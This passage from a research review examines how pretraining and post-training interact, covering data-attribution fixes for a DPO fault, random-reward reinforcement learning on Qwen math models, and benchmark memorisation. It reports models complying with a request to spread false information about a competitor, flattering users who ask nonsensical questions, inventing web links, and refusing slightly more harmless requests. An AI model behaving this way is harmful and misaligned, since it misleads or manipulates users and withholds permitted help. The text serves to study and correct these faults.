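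Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden difference with written music in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models with varying amounts of the music data mixed in, then trained each model on the music until it stopped improving. The models then predicted music about equally well. After further fine-tuning on chemistry text, the models pretrained with more of the music data lost less of this ability.

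This does not necessarily conflict with the order experiment, in which safety text had little benefit unless it came last, because the two studies scheduled their data differently. Feng and colleagues mixed the music throughout pretraining and later trained on the same data, while Lu and colleagues gave the safety text in one block and then trained on something else. A direct comparison would train one model on the safety text in a block and another on the same text spread throughout pretraining.

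### Removing post-training examples

The complementary experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes the post-training, which gives the contrast Y(P, F) − Y(P, F′). The simplest version leaves out a whole stage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reported informally that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. Leaving out the later stages can show how much they contribute, but it can't separate SFT's contribution from pretraining's.

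For a finer comparison, researchers remove the examples that seem responsible for a behavior and repeat the training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire studied a fault that DPO introduced into OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the DPO checkpoint often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. When asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of replies. It refused the same request without the word limit.

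They traced the fault to training data in four steps:

1. They found 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. For each prompt, they ran both replies through the SFT model and subtracted the refusal's average activation from the other reply's. The average of these differences gave a direction for the fault.
2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, they made the same subtraction, taking the preferred response minus the rejected one.
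3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed along the fault's direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.
4. They removed the top 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. A control removed the same number of pairs at random.

Removing the top pairs reduced harmful replies by 63% on a separate set of 120 prompts. Mathematics and instruction following did not get noticeably worse, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests. This result is much stronger evidence than the similarity ranking alone because it shows what happens without those pairs.

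Goodfire also reports larger reductions, but these don't measure the original data's contribution in the same way. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced harmful replies by 78%, but this both removes the encouragement to comply and trains the model to refuse. Twenty models had written the responses, and dropping every pair that involved any of four of them reduced harmful replies by 84%. That was the best result from four ways of choosing the models, and some of the dropped pairs were harmless.

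Filtering has worked less well on other faults. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a study of newer preference data, removing the responsible examples restored refusals but only partly stopped the model from inventing web links. DPO had also taught the model to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its overall sycophancy had hardly changed. The researchers couldn't fully remove this flattery either.

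### Why removal can fail

Rosser and Lee got mostly negative results with the SFT data of Olmo 3 7B. They trained the base model on a sample of 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including political lean, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such wording less often.

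The ranking methods themselves worked in a simpler case. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model ranked highest reduced the rate to zero, while random removal reduced it to 13.9%.

Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the seven behaviors, some less strongly, but didn't increase refusal. Refusal did increase when the coding data included the examples most associated with it. Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the behaviors belong to assistant characters the base model already had, and that almost any assistant-style training activates them. Refusal seems to depend on specific examples. They also raise the possibility that each behavior depends on weak signals spread across all the data, which no filter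 could isolate.

Because Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data, Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removals starting from a checkpoint before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, which fits the explanation that midtraining had already taught some of the behavior. So even the effect of removing particular SFT examples can depend on the base model. Their setup was small, though, with low-rank tuning on 1% of the SFT data, and only about half of the resulting model's replies passed a test for usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the official model.

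Post-training may still matter even if removing suspected examples reduces the behavior no more than removing random ones, because the remaining examples may be enough to produce it.

### What these experiments cost

Pretraining a large model several times is out of reach for most researchers, but the designs here need much less:

| Experiment | Training required | Reported cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
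| Cross-tuning | 12 low-rank fine-tuning runs on existing base models | 5 days per OLMo run and 10 per T5 run, on four A40 GPUs |
| Repeated pretraining runs | Safety training of 75 existing base models, twice each | 1 billion parameters |
| Final window | 500 million tokens per copy, then SFT and DPO | 1 billion parameters, two A100 GPUs for training |
| Early exposure | Pretraining from scratch on about 10 billion tokens | Mostly 135 million parameters |
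| Data removal | One new DPO run per edited dataset | 7 billion parameters, plus about $30 to rank the data |

Cross-tuning's 12 runs take about 360 GPU-days in total, which is a fair amount of compute, though smaller base models would require considerably less. Chang and colleagues could use 150 models because they reused base models that someone else had pretrained and released with several seeds. For most researchers, such collections are the only practical way to study variation between complete pretraining runs.

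*Rewriting History* (2025) proposes changing data from earlier in pretraining by returning to a saved checkpoint, editing the batches that follow and repeating the training from there. This requires the weights, the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps) and the exact order of the data. Few developers release all three.

Varying more design choices quickly increases the number of runs. Five choices, such as the pretraining mix, SFT dataset and preference dataset, make 32 combinations if each has two options. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five choices with 16 of the 32 combinations, selected so that every main effect and every interaction between two choices could be estimated separately. Two seeds per combination made 32 runs, which used about 9.6 billion training tokens in total. This smaller design assumes that interactions among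 three or more choices are small, and running more seeds can't test that assumption.

Small models also limit which traits a researcher can study. Lu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. They could refuse requests, but they couldn't reliably answer difficult questions, so a researcher couldn't use them to test whether a model gives up correct answers to such questions when the user objects. To study that, a researcher could cross-tune larger released base models or repeat only their post-training.

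## Why the same reward training changes one base model and not another

In a well-known example of pretraining interacting with post-training, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in the subject, with five different rewards (*Spurious Rewards*). All five raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 above its initial 49.4%, even though some had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right.

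| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 points |

Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models little, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

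Training this Qwen model with the majority-answer reward produced a gain of 27.1 points over the base model. The training as a whole caused that gain, but the base model had no reinforcement learning of any kind, so it can't show how much the choice of reward mattered. Measuring that requires a control that gets the same training with random rewards, which gives the contrast Y(P, F) − Y(P, F′). Against that control, the majority-answer reward added 5.7 points and the correct reward 7.7. Someone who had invented the majority-answer reward, tested it only on this model, and compared the result only with the base model would naturally have credited the reward with the whole gain. Shao and colleagues found the same pattern in two published training methods, which worked on Qwen models but usually not on others.

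Changing the prompt can also produce much of the gain without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the same group, describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples before anyone claims that it reasons better. The four-cell comparison of prompt formats also showed that part of Qwen's improvement came from adapting to the chat template.

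### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did that training could amplify. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it wrote out the supposed output. It got 60.9% of problems right when it used code and about 28% when it didn't. The Llama instruct models and the OLMo 2 base model wrote no code. An SFT version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of responses but did worse with code than without it.

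Random rewards eventually raised Qwen's use of code to 95.6%. Across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for an average of 58% of the gain in accuracy. Making the base model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using code helps only models that are good at it.

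Code can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python. The model improved about as much on MATH-500 as it had without that condition, though less on harder tests. Unlike the other rewards, correct rewards caused the use of code to rise and then fall as the model became better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning more than a habit.

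### How a coin toss could amplify a habit

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes a response's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. With random rewards, A averages zero for every response. Most of the rewarded responses may be correct, but then most of the penalized ones are too, so the rewards don't favor correct responses.

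Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move a token's probability in one round of updates. With the usual setting of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, the rule blocks further movement in that direction but still allows movement back. Random rewards therefore tend to push the token back toward its old probability.

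Wu and colleagues illustrate why clipping favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such advantage. If Qwen's usual response begins with code, clipping could make code even more common.

Tests of this explanation conflict. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some runs with other random seeds did well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The paper also calculates that clipping's effect on the training signal is at most one-seventeenth the size of the signal. This calculation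 is weaker evidence than the runs, because the signal is random and averages out, while a small bias from clipping can accumulate over many steps.

Chen and colleagues found that the model concentrated its probability on fewer responses when trained with clipping, and that its responses became more varied without it. Accuracy could rise in either case, so clipping doesn't seem to be necessary for the gain. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gain to clipping, and add that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

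### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues propose that random rewards help Qwen recall answers from pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%, without seeing the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained much of MATH-500.

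They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, partly fit this pattern. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' data cutoffs, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

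Evidence from inside the model also suggests recall. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards and restored the base model's weights in one component of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, compared with 78% for the base model. Accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. These layers therefore seem to contribute to the gain on familiar problems but not to mathematics in general.

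Yan and colleagues classed problems as leaked because the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, not because they had found them in the pretraining data. In a later test, they suppressed the suspected recall mechanism only when a detector flagged a prompt. Of 128 newly correct answers, 19 became wrong again. The other 109 stayed correct, either because they didn't depend on recall or because the intervention was too weak to block it.

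Memorization can also involve methods, not just exact answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, but stopped using code when the same problem was given a different story. Qwen may have learned methods that certain wordings trigger.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their responses are already correct. Correct responses receive less credit under random rewards than they should. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are.

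The formula helps explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves. The loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, so those responses receive no net credit on average with random rewards, however strong the model is. The expected loss is also the same for a group with only two correct responses as for one with 14.

The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly. So random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family. But Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama model's base and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so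 the result doesn't rule out memorization.

Wu and colleagues reject the strength explanation because Qwen, though strong, didn't improve on new arithmetic. But a model can be strong on some problems and weak on others. The arithmetic was both new to Qwen and difficult for it, so either could explain why it didn't improve.

### Identical responses, different checkpoints

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the quality of the responses it trains on. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, and had each write a set of responses to generated school-level mathematics problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with the same random rewards, for 500 updates. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

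| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

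The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints. The averages are more reliable than the best run, because picking the best run of random training uses the correct answers.

The size of the difference, however, depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. With the midtraining responses, average accuracy rose from 2.5% to 5.4% in one checkpoint and from 13.5% to 27.2% in the other, but the increases in log-odds are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.87. A comparison of two OLMo checkpoints avoids this problem because both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. In their best runs with correct rewards, they reached 8.5% and 55%.

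Mao and colleagues' results don't fit a simple version of either rival explanation. The problems were new, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers, and an accuracy of 13.5% is low. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. Training with this instruction raised one midtraining checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on the instruction may have made an existing skill easier to use, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned a better way to produce answers.

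The effect also varied during midtraining. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Four of eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. A single run on a single checkpoint could therefore suggest that random rewards help OLMo 2, hurt it, or make little difference.

### What the dispute has settled

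A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so Qwen's large gain must come from abilities or memories it already had, along with information in the prompts. The gain depends on the starting checkpoint, so a result on one model family doesn't establish that a reward works in general. MATH-500 is a poor test of Qwen because the model has memorized answers from it, but memorization can't explain every gain from random rewards.

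The mechanism is still unsettled, because each explanation has some results against it. The effect of training also depends on the base model when only some of the rewards are wrong, though the difference is less extreme. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% with accurate rewards. Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

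The training prompts matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 general chatbot prompts. The mathematics prompts improved its mathematics, while the general ones barely helped on one test and lowered its score on another. But an SFT version of Olmo 3 trained on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, with little change in general knowledge. Repeated training on a narrow subject may strengthen what the model already tends to do, which helps only if that tendency is good. The two sets of prompts differed in number as well as subject, so the experiment doesn't fully separate those effects.

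### Coverage

Random rewards are an unusual case, but they bear on the broader question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only elicits what the base model could already do. Much of the answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to good responses.

Most RLVR uses a sparse reward, which is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. If every response in a group gets 0, every reward equals the group's average and the algorithm learns nothing from that group. If p is the chance that one response succeeds, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 43% when p is 3.5%, but only about 8% when p is 0.5%. If p is one in a million, even 1,000 such groups have less than a 2% chance of containing a success, and a larger reward wouldn't help because the model has to sample a behavior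 before it can be rewarded.

Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular movie quotation.

| Model | Before training | After sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Every run used the same reward. The two Qwen3-8B rows are the most informative because they show that raising the quotation's starting probability in the same model was enough to make the reward work. Comparing only Qwen2-7B with its trained version would have suggested that this reward reliably teaches the quotation.

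### Rewards for partial progress

A dense reward gives credit for partial success, which can make up for poor coverage. Suppose a solution has five steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the solution about once in 100,000 tries, so a sparse reward is almost useless. But one response in ten gets the first step right. If training on the dense reward makes that step common, the model will start to reach the second step often enough to learn it, and so on.

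Clay and colleagues tried this with one AIME problem. The dense reward came from a language model that gave credit for five parts of the known solution. They also used SFT to make the correct answer more or less likely before reinforcement learning.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
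| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When trained with the dense reward, the unmodified model combined reasoning steps in ways that differed from the solution used in SFT. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense, accurate rewards can teach behaviors that the base model almost never produces, and that the usual limit comes from sparse rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

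The results support that conclusion only in part. The unmodified model already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 attempts. The model that never solved it still failed with dense rewards, although it earned more partial credit. The starting model was an instruct model, not a base model. The researchers also trained and tested on the same problem, with a reward built from its solution, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned a method it could use on other problems.

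### The case for new learning

Clay and colleagues describe the best-known evidence for the elicitation view, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. The study measured pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but their base models caught up as k grew. This suggests that training mostly helped the models find solutions in fewer tries. The success of random rewards in Qwen is further evidence for the elicitation view.

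Some results are harder to describe as elicitation alone. With correct rewards, Wu and colleagues' Qwen model did better on new arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. More attempts might have closed that gap, but training did more than make the model give its usual best answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not pass the best-of-16 mark, so the result also depended on the starting model.

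Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question in chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pretrained models on human games, used SFT to teach them written-out reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the SFT model had almost never made.

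This shows that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences. But Shen and colleagues compared the result with the SFT model, so some of those moves may have been more common in the base model. The "nearly absent" moves were also still possible, and since a chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, a model can find a rare move far more easily than a rare proof. Pretraining loss still predicted performance after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The same pattern held in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

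### Rare before training, common afterward

"The base model can do it in many tries" and "post-training caused it" answer different questions, and both can be true. Suppose that a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model in 60%:

| Invented figures | Base model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one try | 2% | 60% | +58 points |
| Solved at least once in 200 tries | 98% | nearly 100% | +2 points |

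Training caused the 58-point increase that someone who asks once will notice. The second row shows that the base model could already produce a correct solution. That ability may also explain why training worked, since a sparse reward can only reinforce successes that occur. A base model that succeeded once in a million attempts might have gained nothing from the same training.

A high score over many tries doesn't always mean the base model had a useful ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,000 tries. Researchers therefore need to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Someone using the base model would also have to recognize the one good solution among hundreds of bad ones, which is much less necessary with the trained model.
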